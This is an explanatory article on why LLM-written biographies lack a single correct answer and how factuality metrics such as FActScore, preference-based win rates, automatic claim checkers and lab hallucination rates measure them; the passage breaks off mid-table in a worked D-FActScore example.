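# Why generated biographies have no single correct answer, and what that does to preference-based evaluation

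## What it means for a biography to have no correct answer

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a user gives it (the prompt). Models often answer factual prompts with fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Developers try to reduce these through alignment, a further stage of training meant to make a model follow instructions and give helpful, truthful answers. To find out whether alignment worked, researchers measure how truthful the model's writing is before and after it. They commonly do this by giving the model a person's name, asking for a biography and checking its accuracy.

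Biography writing is open-ended generation, meaning that many different texts are acceptable answers to the same prompt. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tested models with prompts worded like "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie". Here are three possible answers to this prompt.

- **One sentence.** Marie Curie (1867–1934) was a Polish-born physicist and chemist who worked in France and won two Nobel Prizes.
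- **The laboratory.** Marie Curie found that the mineral pitchblende was about four times as active as uranium and concluded that it must contain some unknown, far more active substance. In 1898 she and Pierre Curie announced two new elements, polonium and radium, and in 1910 she isolated pure radium metal. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, and received the 1911 Nobel Prize in Chemistry alone.
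- **The life.** Maria Skłodowska grew up in Warsaw, studied at the clandestine Flying University and worked as a governess to help pay for her sister's medical studies in Paris. She moved to Paris herself in 1891 and married Pierre Curie in 1895. He died in a road accident in 1906. In 1911 the press made a scandal of her affair with the physicist Paul Langevin. During the First World War she set up mobile X-ray units for field hospitals. She died of aplastic anaemia in 1934.

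Every statement in all three biographies is true. The laboratory biography omits her childhood and death, and the life biography omits radium and both Nobel Prizes. Most readers would probably consider the life biography's omissions serious, but there is no official biography of Marie Curie that it fails to match.

Unlike a biography, a short factual question has a reference answer, a text fixed in advance that a grader can use to mark any reply right or wrong. For "In which city was Marie Curie born?", the reference answer is "Warsaw". *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 such questions. Each question had to have "a single, indisputable answer", which required careful phrasing. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" was not acceptable because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would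 be correct, so the question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company".

A language model then compares each reply with the reference and gives one of three grades. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge. It is not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. For example, one question was which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with a hedge, that van Dijk also scored is incorrect, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

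Even these references have faults. When a third person independently answered 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues attributed 2.8% of the answers to real problems in the data, such as two reputable websites giving different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later cleaned the set in *SimpleQA Verified*, partly by dropping questions whose sources pointed to more than one answer and by giving some numerical questions an acceptable range (33.7586 to 33.8022 for the longitude of Lilongwe). *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar test with a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases where the grader cannot tell whether the reply and the reference agree.

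These are all repairs to an existing reference. The evaluators know what a good reference looks like, so they can fix or discard a question that lacks one. The Curie prompt has no reference to repair. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they avoided this problem, and they leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones.

### The claim and the whole answer

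A biography contains many claims, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information, such as "Marie Curie died in 1934". Some papers call a claim an "atomic fact", which is a little misleading, since it may be false. Ground truth is the correct result that a measurement is meant to recover. For a single claim, the ground truth is whether the claim is true, and there is ordinarily an answer even if nobody knows it. For a whole biography, the ground truth would have to be the correct biography, and an evaluator would need four things that nobody has to write it.

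The first is a complete list of the truths about the person. An encyclopedia article isn't complete, because its editors have already chosen what to include. There is also no obvious way to count the entries. The sentence about the 1903 prize could be one claim, or separate claims about the year, the field and each of the two people who shared it.

Suppose someone listed fifty true claims about Curie. The evaluator would still need a rule for selecting among them. There are more than ten billion ways to choose ten claims out of fifty, even before deciding on order or wording. Most of those selections would make poor biographies, but a great many would make good ones, and nothing in the prompt singles one out.

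The claims would also need weights. Curie married in a dark blue outfit that she later wore in the laboratory for years, and she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. Both claims are true, but hardly anyone would treat them as equally important in a short biography. How much more the prize should count depends on who is reading and why.

Finally, biographies vary in length. Min and colleagues had twelve language models write biographies of 500 people and counted the claims. The averages ran from about 17 claims per biography for one version of Alpaca to about 61 for GPT-4. Human-written biographies of the same people averaged 29. These averages describe how long those texts were, and they are no reason to mark a biography down for having 17 claims or 61.

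Some biographies are still worse than others. One that says Curie was born in Paris contains an error, and even a wholly true biography can be bad. Min and colleagues give the example of a generated biography of Mary I of England that says she lost her place in the line of succession and was declared illegitimate, but doesn't explain how she regained her place and came to the throne. They regard this as a significant omission, and it is hard to disagree. But they had to rely on their own view of what matters in Mary's life, because checking each sentence against a history book would not have revealed the omission.

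A checker, whether a person or a program, can only compare a claim with an evidence source, not with the world itself. The evidence source is a body of text chosen for the purpose, such as Wikipedia or a set of web search results. A claim is supported if the evidence source backs it. Min and colleagues chose this standard over "a single global truth" because users trust particular sources and sources can conflict.

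A source can omit true claims and support false ones. One generated biography included the claim that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. His Wikipedia page didn't mention this, so annotators marked the claim as not supported, though it may well be true. Wikipedia was also inconsistent about the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala: a table correctly listed one debut-director award, while a sentence elsewhere credited him with several. A checker that read only the sentence would accept a false claim. Accounts also differ on whether Curie missed election to the French Academy of Sciences in 1911 by one vote or two. There is a correct answer, but a checker's verdict would depend on which account it had been given.

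Human verdicts do not solve this problem. *DeepFact* (2026), a paper on checking long research reports written by AI systems, calls it fragile to collect expert labels once and treat them as ground truth. Experts miss things in long documents, and few people are qualified to check these reports. A biography of a well-known person is easier to check, but a label on a claim is still a person's judgment about a source and may be unreliable.

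### Why researchers chose biographies anyway

Researchers had good reasons to choose biographies for so much work on truthfulness, even though the task has no single correct answer. Min and colleagues argue that biographies consist of objective, specific statements that can be verified, whereas an essay on a political question would be full of opinions and vague generalities. Evaluators can also vary the subjects' nationality, profession and fame. Wikipedia covers people reasonably well and is reasonably consistent with itself. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe the factuality of biographies as "relatively easy" to evaluate, because Wikipedia has enough information on public figures and most facts about a person are not open to debate. They add that truthfulness can be the sole aim of training on this task, but not on a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

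This argument is about claims, and the evidence mostly supports it at that level. Min and colleagues had two annotators label each item in a tenth of their data. The two agreed on 96% of the labels for biographies by InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI, a system that searches the web before answering. They would not agree that often if the labels were a matter of taste. Factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported, is therefore a meaningful quantity, and it is what Min and colleagues' FActScore estimates.

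But the annotators did not have to agree on which claims a biography of each person should contain, so their agreement is no evidence that such a list exists. Min and colleagues don't claim that one does. They assume that every claim has equal weight, say that their score ignores omissions, and recommend reporting it with the average number of claims and the rate of abstention (how often a model declines to answer). "Biographies are easy to check" is therefore a fair summary of their position if it means that the claims in them are easy to check, but a reader would be wrong to take a high score to mean that the model wrote the right biography.

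People worry about false claims in biographies, and these can be counted even without a reference answer. If a model makes fewer of them after training and its answers otherwise stay about the same, it seems to have improved. But if the answers also become shorter, vaguer, or longer and fuller, their content has changed along with the number of errors, and someone has to judge the whole answer to decide how to trade one against the other.

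### Preferences in place of a reference

When a prompt has no reference answer, an evaluator can still compare two answers to it. In preference-based evaluation, a judge sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The judge may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model used to compare answers. The prompt, the two answers and the label recording the choice make up a preference pair. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to another model's. Lin and colleagues, for example, use AlpacaEval, in which a version of GPT-4 Turbo compares two models' answers to 805 varied instructions. A win rate is always relative to an opponent, so a model can win 60% of the time against a poor opponent and still write poor biographies.

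To get from choices to scores, researchers usually rely on a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) places it in a line of work on paired comparisons that goes back to the 1920s. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a number r, its reward, which nobody observes directly, and assumes that

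P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If the two rewards are equal, the judge picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Because only the difference matters, adding 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would not change any prediction, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model, a network trained to predict these numbers, as a proxy learned from comparisons, not an absolute measuring device.

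Training such a network means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each pair adds a penalty of −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, the penalty is about 0.13; if it is 2 lower, the penalty is about 2.13. Training requires no information about what made the preferred answer better.

The main weakness of preference labels for biographies is that they combine truth, detail, relevance and style into one number. Suppose one biography of Curie has ten claims, all true, and another has thirty, three of them false, but is better written. A judge who picks the second may have noticed the errors and thought the extra detail worth them, missed the errors, or just liked the prose. The label is the same in each case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) makes this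 point about preference labels in general, and adds that Bradley-Terry reward models suit only qualities that matter everywhere and are visible on the surface, such as style, politeness and detail. A judge can see the length of an answer at a glance but has to look up whether Curie isolated radium in 1910 or in 1902. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even in a wrong answer, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists a bias towards longer answers among the Bradley-Terry model's known limitations.

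If a collection contains many pairs of biographies that differ in accuracy and little else, an analyst can estimate how much accuracy mattered to the judges who compared them. If those judges don't check dates, a large and careful collection will measure their preferences precisely, but it won't show how much accuracy would matter to people who do check.

The Bradley-Terry model also fits poorly when judges want different things, as is to be expected with biographies. Suppose three judges rank the three biographies of Curie given above. The first is in a hurry and prefers the single sentence, then the laboratory biography, then the life. The second is interested in science and prefers the laboratory biography, then the life, then the single sentence. The third wants to know about the person and prefers the life, then the single sentence, then the laboratory biography. By two votes to one,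 the single sentence beats the laboratory biography, the laboratory biography beats the life, and the life beats the single sentence. No assignment of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The best the model can do is give all three biographies the same reward and predict an even split on every pair, which hides that each judge had a clear ranking.

An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by asking a narrower question than which biography is better overall. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) uses an automatic check to estimate which of two biographies has the lower rate of factual errors, and records that one as preferred. If the check is reliable, it is clear what decided the label. However, the label does not measure whether the preferred text was a good biography.

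Tian and colleagues made these pairs to train a model, whereas an evaluation leaves the models unchanged and uses a judge's preferences to compute a number such as a win rate. A developer can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the language model to write answers with higher rewards, or can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without a separate reward model. Lin and colleagues use preferences for both purposes, training with DPO on preference pairs and measuring how well the resulting model follows instructions by its win rate on AlpacaEval.

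A flaw in judges' preferences makes an evaluation misleading without changing the model, but if those preferences are used for training, the model learns the flaw. If judges favour long biographies whether or not the details are right, training on their choices will tend to produce long biographies. If the developer then evaluates the trained model with judges who share that taste, its win rate will rise and the extra errors will not show.

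## Checking a biography claim by claim: FActScore

Min and colleagues designed FActScore to estimate factual precision without a correct biography for comparison.

### How the score works

The evaluator asks the model for a biography of each person on a list and excludes any refusals. Someone then splits each remaining biography into claims, checks each claim against Wikipedia and calculates the share that Wikipedia supports. The model's score is the average of these shares.

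In one example from the data, a model wrote that Ylona Garcia had appeared in television shows such as *ASAP*, *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* and *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. This sentence contains eight claims. Wikipedia supported four: that she had appeared in various television shows, that she had appeared in *ASAP*, that *ASAP* is a television show, and what its initials stand for. It did not support the two claims that she had appeared in the other shows. The annotators labelled the last two claims, that those titles are television shows, irrelevant because they don't belong in her biography if she wasn't in the shows. The sentence scores 4 out of 8, or 50%.

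Min and colleagues count claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Under an all-or-nothing rule, a text with two-thirds of its claims supported and one with a tenth supported could both score zero.

In their notation, the score of one answer y and the score of a model M are

f(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ I[a is supported by C], summed over every claim a in A_y

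FActScore(M) = E[ f(M_x) | M_x responds ], averaged over the prompts x in X.

A_y is the list of claims in the answer, |A_y| is the number of claims, and C is the evidence source. I[...] equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. M_x is the model's answer to prompt x. E is the average over biographies, so a biography with ten claims counts as much as one with sixty.

The condition "M_x responds" restricts the average to prompts that the model answered. Suppose a model writes biographies of 80 famous people, with 80% of the claims supported, and 20 obscure people, with 15% supported. Its score is 67%. If it learns to decline the 20 obscure names, its score rises to 80%, although it knows no more than before. Declining may well be the better behaviour, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the model knows more or just declines more often.

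The definition also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims in an answer matter equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they think the combination meets these conditions "to a reasonable degree".

Equal weight is the hardest of these to accept. "*ASAP* is a television show" earned as much credit as "Garcia appeared in *ASAP*", although the first claim isn't about Garcia. The weight of a piece of information also depends on how someone splits the sentence. Min and colleagues gave a model worked examples of splitting, including a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins. Its claims include that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11, and that he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo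 11 in 1969. A biography that gets this right is credited with three supported claims for what most readers would call one fact.

Finally, the formula counts claims that C supports, rather than claims that are true. The annotators applied this strictly, under instructions not to rely on other sources or their own knowledge, and to mark a claim as not supported if the information wasn't in Wikipedia. This makes disputes easier to settle, since anyone who doubts a label can check Wikipedia. The disadvantage is that "not supported" covers both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention.

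### The human study of 2023

Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The sample covered four regions of the world and five levels of fame, measured by how often a person appears in text like that used to train models and by views of their Wikipedia page. They tested InstructGPT and ChatGPT, two OpenAI models that answered without looking anything up, and PerplexityAI, which searched the web.

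InstructGPT drafted the list of claims for each biography, and human annotators corrected it, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour qualification test then labelled the claims. Checking one biography cost about $4.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. All three systems are long out of date, so these scores don't show how accurate the models of 2026 are. PerplexityAI's score was the surprising one at the time, because a system with a search engine could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Its citations didn't help readers find the errors, because they appeared in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

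Scores were much lower for less famous people. ChatGPT's fell from 80% for the best-known group to 16% for the least-known, so its overall score of 58.3% depends heavily on who is in the sample. It would have been much higher for a list of heads of state. Errors also became more common towards the end of each biography. Min and colleagues suggest that models put common information such as nationality and profession first, and that early mistakes lead to later ones.

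The published percentages also show how much the counting rules matter. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of the prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%. If each refusal counted as a score of zero, ChatGPT would have 50.0%, and its lead over InstructGPT would shrink from about 16 points to about 8. Irrelevant claims, which the annotators would have deleted from the biographies, stay in the denominator of the published scores and lower them as much as errors do. They made up about 16% of the claims in the biographies that PerplexityAI wrote, often because it had copied search results about something else. Without them, its score would rise by about 14 points, to roughly 85%. The order of the three systems is the same under all these rules.

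### Where the labels give way

Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the claim. PerplexityAI was clearly wrong when it said that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023 rather than November 2020, and that the baseball player Eric Hacker was named Pitcher of the Year rather than Pitcher of the Week.

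The annotators rejected another seven claims after reading a whole page, often because it didn't mention something they would expect it to mention if the claim were true. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's notable films, but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. These omissions are good evidence against a leading role but much weaker evidence against a small one. Another of the seven claims was that Kang Ji-hwan gave money to charities. The evidence against it is weaker still, since encyclopedias don't usually record an actor's donations.

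Five claims were subjective. In one case, PerplexityAI had copied a journalist's tribute to the actor Chadwick Boseman, which Wikipedia quotes, and presented it as fact. Neither label fits well, because the words are in Wikipedia but only as someone's opinion. Annotators had mislabeled three more claims. For example, one annotator rejected the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which Wikipedia confirms on the newspaper's page but not on his. Of the last two, one was irrelevant and the other was the claim about Sajid Nadiadwala's awards, on which Wikipedia is inconsistent.

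So a sentence in the evidence source directly contradicted fewer than half of these claims. Thirty claims are too few to show that most errors in the study were doubtful, and they come from the system with the fewest unsupported claims, where borderline cases probably make up a larger share than they would for InstructGPT.

Min and colleagues also tested how often Wikipedia's gaps led annotators to reject true claims. They took 30 unsupported claims that ChatGPT had made about obscure people and searched the whole web for each. Three had support elsewhere, including one about a memoir by Hibo Wardere that was listed on Google Books. If that rate held for all of ChatGPT's unsupported claims, its score would rise by about 3 points. The score would still be low, but the increase is as large as some of the differences between models that people now care about.

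In other cases two annotators read the same page and disagreed. Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of these disagreements to claims where both answers were defensible. The title of Gerhard Fischer's Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, and people widely credit him with inventing the metal detector, but he only commercialised it. Whether Boseman was a producer depends on whether producing one music video is enough. Such cases were rare, since annotators agreed on 91% of labels overall, but they show that a claim can be short, specific and about a real person and still have no clear label.

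Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, had 29 models write about his own life so that he could judge their claims from personal knowledge instead of Wikipedia. But his method covers only one person, and even he has no single correct biography to compare the models' answers with.

### High scores for poor biographies

Even with perfect labels, a biography can score well while leaving out something important. Suppose the biography of Mary I that doesn't explain how she came to the throne makes 12 claims, all supported, and so scores 100%. If the model covered the missing episode in ten more claims and got one of them wrong, the score would drop to 21 out of 22, or 95%. Most readers would prefer the longer version. A model could also raise its score by stopping early, since errors become more common towards the end.

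Two models can reach the same score with very different texts. The smallest versions of Alpaca and Vicuna, two open models of 2023, both scored around 40%, but Alpaca's biographies averaged about 17 claims and Vicuna's about 46. Alpaca therefore made roughly 7 supported and 10 unsupported claims per biography, while Vicuna made 18 and 27. A reader who wants information and can check it might choose Vicuna, while one who will repeat it unchecked would be safer with Alpaca. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims and the rate of abstention alongside the score, which helps to distinguish such models. Some failures would still not show up in these figures, such as a biography that combines supported claims about two people with the same name.

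### Letting a model do the checking

Min and colleagues wanted to compare 6,500 biographies. Human checks would have cost 4 dollars each, or 26,000 dollars in total, so they automated the check. InstructGPT splits each biography into claims. For each claim, a search program retrieves the five most relevant passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A language model is then given the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?", and its answer is used as the verdict on the claim.

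Retrieval matters because a model without it guesses. Several checkers accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. One of them made this mistake even with retrieved passages, so Min and colleagues tried adding another test. This test hides each word of the claim in turn and estimates how likely a separate model would be to supply that word. The separate model fills gaps by finding matching phrases in a body of text. The claim fails if the average probability is too low. In the combined version, a claim counts as supported only if it passes both tests.

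FActScore's main result is an error rate below 2%, where error is the difference between the automatic checker's average score and the human annotators'. On ChatGPT's biographies, the combined checker, built on a small version of Meta's LLaMA model, gave an average score of 58.7%, compared with 58.3% from the annotators, an error of 0.4 points.

An average can be this close even when many individual verdicts are wrong. For example, a checker might judge 100 claims, of which 58 are supported, and wrongly reject 12 supported claims and wrongly accept 12 unsupported ones. It would still count 58 supported claims, the correct total, despite getting 24 verdicts wrong.

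The real checker was probably not much better than the imaginary one. Min and colleagues also measured how well it found unsupported claims, using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of claims it rejected that were unsupported and the share of unsupported claims it rejected. The imaginary checker has an F1 of 71.4. The real one, whose average was off by 0.4 points, had an F1 of 70.5. A checker that used ChatGPT with retrieval judged individual claims better, with an F1 of 80.2, but its average was 6.8 points too high because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims.

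Even judging claims by coin toss can give a fairly small average error. A coin would give every model a score of about 50%, which is only 7.5 points off for InstructGPT, while LLaMA with retrieval alone was off by 14.1. A small average error is therefore useful for estimating a model's average score but little help in deciding which claims to delete from a biography.

Many of the wrong verdicts come from the search step. Min and colleagues looked at 30 mistakes by the ChatGPT-based checker and found that in 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence. For instance, a checker may need to read the whole page to establish that an actor was not in a film. In another 17%, the checker had the right passage, but other passages led it to the wrong verdict.

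The best checker also varied by system. The combined LLaMA checker was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but 9.9 points too low for PerplexityAI. The checker using ChatGPT with retrieval was within 0.8 points for PerplexityAI but at least 5 points off for the other two. No single checker kept its error below 2% for all three systems, so the headline figure holds only if the evaluator picks the right checker for each. Min and colleagues advise running both checkers and reporting how well they agree.

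A little algebra explains why this happens. Let s be the share of claims that are really supported, p the share of supported claims that the checker wrongly rejects, and q the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. The checker will report

estimated score = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)q.

Suppose the checker rejects 20% of supported claims (p) and accepts 30% of unsupported ones (q). When 60% of a model's claims are supported, these mistakes cancel and the estimate is correct. A model with a real score of 42.5% gets an estimate of about 51%, because more of its claims are unsupported and the checker wrongly accepts some of them. A model with a real score of 71.5% gets about 66%, because more of its claims are supported and the checker wrongly rejects some of them. A checker with the same error rates may therefore be accurate for a weak model and inaccurate for a strong one.

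The same formula applies when comparing a model before and after training. If p and q stay fixed, the measured gain equals the real gain multiplied by (1 − p − q). In this example, a real gain of 29 points would be measured as 14.5. If training also changes the model's style, p and q may change too, and the measured gain could then be too small or too large.

### Rankings and levels

The original checkers relied on commercial models that their owner can change or withdraw. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) rebuilt the method to work with openly available models and tested four of them as checkers on the claims that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled. The table compares their scores, in percentages, with those of three original checkers.

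| Checker | Tested by | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI | PerplexityAI minus InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Min and colleagues | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA, retrieval only | Min and colleagues | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaMA, both tests | Min and colleagues | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT, retrieval only | Min and colleagues | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 | 24.7 |
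| Gemma | Lage and Ostermann | 48.8 | 60.0 | 67.3 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.1 | Lage and Ostermann | 45.3 | 56.7 | 62.5 | 17.2 |
| Qwen | Lage and Ostermann | 42.8 | 49.7 | 52.6 | 9.8 |
| Olmo | Lage and Ostermann | 67.1 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 15.3 |

Six of the seven automatic checkers ranked the three systems in the same order as the human annotators did. The exception is LLaMA with retrieval alone, which ranked ChatGPT above PerplexityAI. The scores themselves vary much more, with InstructGPT's ranging from 41% to 67% depending on the checker. Every automatic checker gave a smaller gap between the best and worst systems than the annotators did, as the formula predicts for checkers that make mistakes in both directions. With Qwen, the gap shrinks from 29 points to less than 10.

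Lage and Ostermann then rescored the biographies that ten models had written in the original study, using Olmo to split them into claims and Gemma to check the claims. The new scores correlated with the original ones at above 0.99, but GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% with ChatGPT as the checker to 50.08% with Gemma. ChatGPT's fell from 71.6% to 46.52%, and that of the weakest model, StableLM, from 17.3% to 9.20%.

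Two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still differ in size, because correlation measures only whether they rise and fall together along a straight line. If an evaluator cut every score by a third, the correlation with the original scores would be exactly 1. The ten models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, and a high correlation is easier to get over such a wide range than among ten models of similar quality.

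It isn't clear why the new scores are so much lower. Gemma came within about 6 points of the human scores when it checked claims that people had already split, so Gemma is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The splitting step is another obvious possible cause. Lage and Ostermann tested it by comparing each of Olmo's claims with the most similar human one, which would not show whether Olmo produced more claims, or more repetitive ones, than a person would. Changing only the splitter would settle the question, but they didn't run that experiment.

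Rankings are therefore fairly reliable when the models' scores are far apart and all come from the same method. In every version, GPT-4's biographies scored higher for precision than Alpaca's, and Alpaca's scored higher than StableLM's. When scores are close, the order can depend on the version. GPT-4 led ChatGPT by 1.5 points with one original checker and by 3.6 points in OpenFActScore, but trailed by half a point with the other original checker.

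A score means little unless the reader knows how it was measured. GPT-4's scores of 73% and 50% are both correct results for the same biographies, obtained by different methods, and neither is the percentage of its statements that are true. Scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same biography subjects, method of splitting text into claims, evidence source, checker and treatment of refusals. The measured size of an improvement is nearly as unreliable, because an imperfect checker will usually shrink it by an unknown factor.

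### How laboratories use biography prompts now

Some AI companies still use these prompts but score the answers differently. For the safety tests reported in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI took prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, a set of questions asking for detailed answers about objects and concepts. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt. Separate runs of o3 then took the claims in groups of ten, searched the web up to three times for each claim, and marked it true, false or unsure.

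Almost every part of the method has changed since 2023. The evidence comes from the web instead of Wikipedia. The judge leaves out irrelevant claims, which counted against the model in the 2023 scores. It is also given the whole answer, so it can avoid penalising a model for a claim that o3 extracted badly. If the evidence doesn't settle a claim, the judge can mark it "unsure", whereas Min and colleagues' annotators had to mark it as not supported. OpenAI reports the share of claims with errors, so lower is better, but a 1% error rate in its report is not equivalent to a FActScore of 99%.

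With web browsing, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had errors in 1.0% of its claims on the biography prompts and o3 had errors in 5.7%, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Without browsing, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. The results with browsing partly measure how well a model looks people up. The method can also miss errors in these results, because a model can copy a mistake from a web page and the judge can then find the same page and accept it.

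When measured error rates are as low as 1%, the judge's mistakes matter. If o3 wrongly rejected one correct claim in a hundred, a model that made no errors would have a measured error rate of 1%. OpenAI compared a similar judge, used on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT conversations, with human checkers and found that they agreed on 75% of claims. When its staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the humans did. This offers some reassurance about the judge, but it also means that the human labels were not a reliable standard. The comparison between the two models is more reliable than either rate, because a judge that errs equally often on both would not produce a gap of 1.0% against 5.7% between equally accurate models.

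A low error rate per claim can still leave many biographies with an error. If 1% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 40% of biographies with 50 claims will contain at least one error. OpenAI warned in its announcement of GPT-5.2 that, for this reason, error rates per claim are far lower than error rates per answer. It also warned that the models it used to detect errors may make mistakes.

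For the ChatGPT-style prompts, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives both the error rate and the average number of correct claims per answer. The second number is close to the companion figure that Min and colleagues had asked for. GPT-5's reasoning version had a much lower error rate than o3 (4.5% of claims against 12.7%) but made slightly fewer correct claims per answer (7.2 against 7.7). The charts for the biography prompts show only error rates, so readers can't make the same comparison there.

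xAI used the biography prompts too. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), an announcement of a new model, describes FActScore as a public test of 500 biography questions and reports the average percentage of claims with major or minor errors, for a model with web search. By VentureBeat's account the figure fell from 9.89% to 2.97%. The announcement doesn't name the judge or the evidence source. Both companies keep the name FActScore for a number that goes down when a model improves, whereas the original goes up.

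OpenAI's later reports rely on other tests. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI measured hallucination with SimpleQA's short questions. For GPT-5.2, it went back to prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, with a judge model that can search the web (*Update to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). Among other developers, Google DeepMind (2025) has its own suite of four FACTS benchmarks, and *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes results on SimpleQA Verified.

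OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) evaluates the factuality of the company's newest flagship model on conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI measured how often the new model's answer contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. A flagged error gives the evaluator one specific thing to look for, which a biography prompt does not. OpenAI expects error rates on these conversations to be much higher than in ordinary use, because it selected cases in which earlier models had already gone wrong. The rates can be used to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, but not to estimate how often a user should expect an error.

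## True claims that add up to a false biography

FActScore checks each claim separately, so it misses errors in how a text combines its claims. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied one such error, mixing facts about people who share a name into one biography. One Dick Hanley was a swimmer born in 1936, and another, known for American football, died in 1970. Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, combined the swimmer's birth with the other man's death, so a reader would conclude that the swimmer had died in his thirties. Each claim is supported by one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

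Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. The names averaged 4.6 articles each. For each name, a search program retrieved five 100-word passages from Wikipedia, and each model had to write a biography from those passages alone. The passages kept titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)", which gave the models some help in telling the people apart.

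An answer can cover several people who share a name without misleading readers. One text on Joseph F. Smith described a president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints and then introduced a Pennsylvania politician of the same name. By contrast, a text on John Hemming, which also had a FActScore of 100%, began with the historian and explorer but then attributed to him the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

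### Checking each person's claims together

Chiang and Lee's repair, D-FActScore, has four steps.

1. Extract the claims, as for FActScore.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. The Hanley text has one group and the Smith text has two.
3. Match each group to one real person. Human annotators choose the person's Wikipedia page themselves. The automatic version picks the person whose page supports the most claims in the group, considering only people who appear in the five retrieved passages.
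4. Check every claim in the group against that person's page and no other.

The score is the share of all claims that pass:

D-FActScore(y) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ_i Σ I[a is supported by C_i].

The inner sum runs over the claims a in group i, and C_i is the page of the person matched to that group. The John Hemming text scores 71%.

A full calculation can use two invented Norwegians named Anna Berg, one a chemist and the other a skier. A model writes that Anna Berg was a Norwegian chemist, born in Bergen in 1925, who taught at the University of Oslo, skied at the 1952 Winter Olympics, finished fourth in the slalom and died in 1990.

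| Claim about Anna Berg | Chemist's page | Skier's page |
|---|---|---|
| She was Norwegian | supports | supports |
| She was a chemist | supports | |
| She was born in Bergen | supports | |
| She was born in 1925 | supports | |
| She taught at the University of Oslo | supports | |
| She skied at the 1952 Winter Olympics | | supports |
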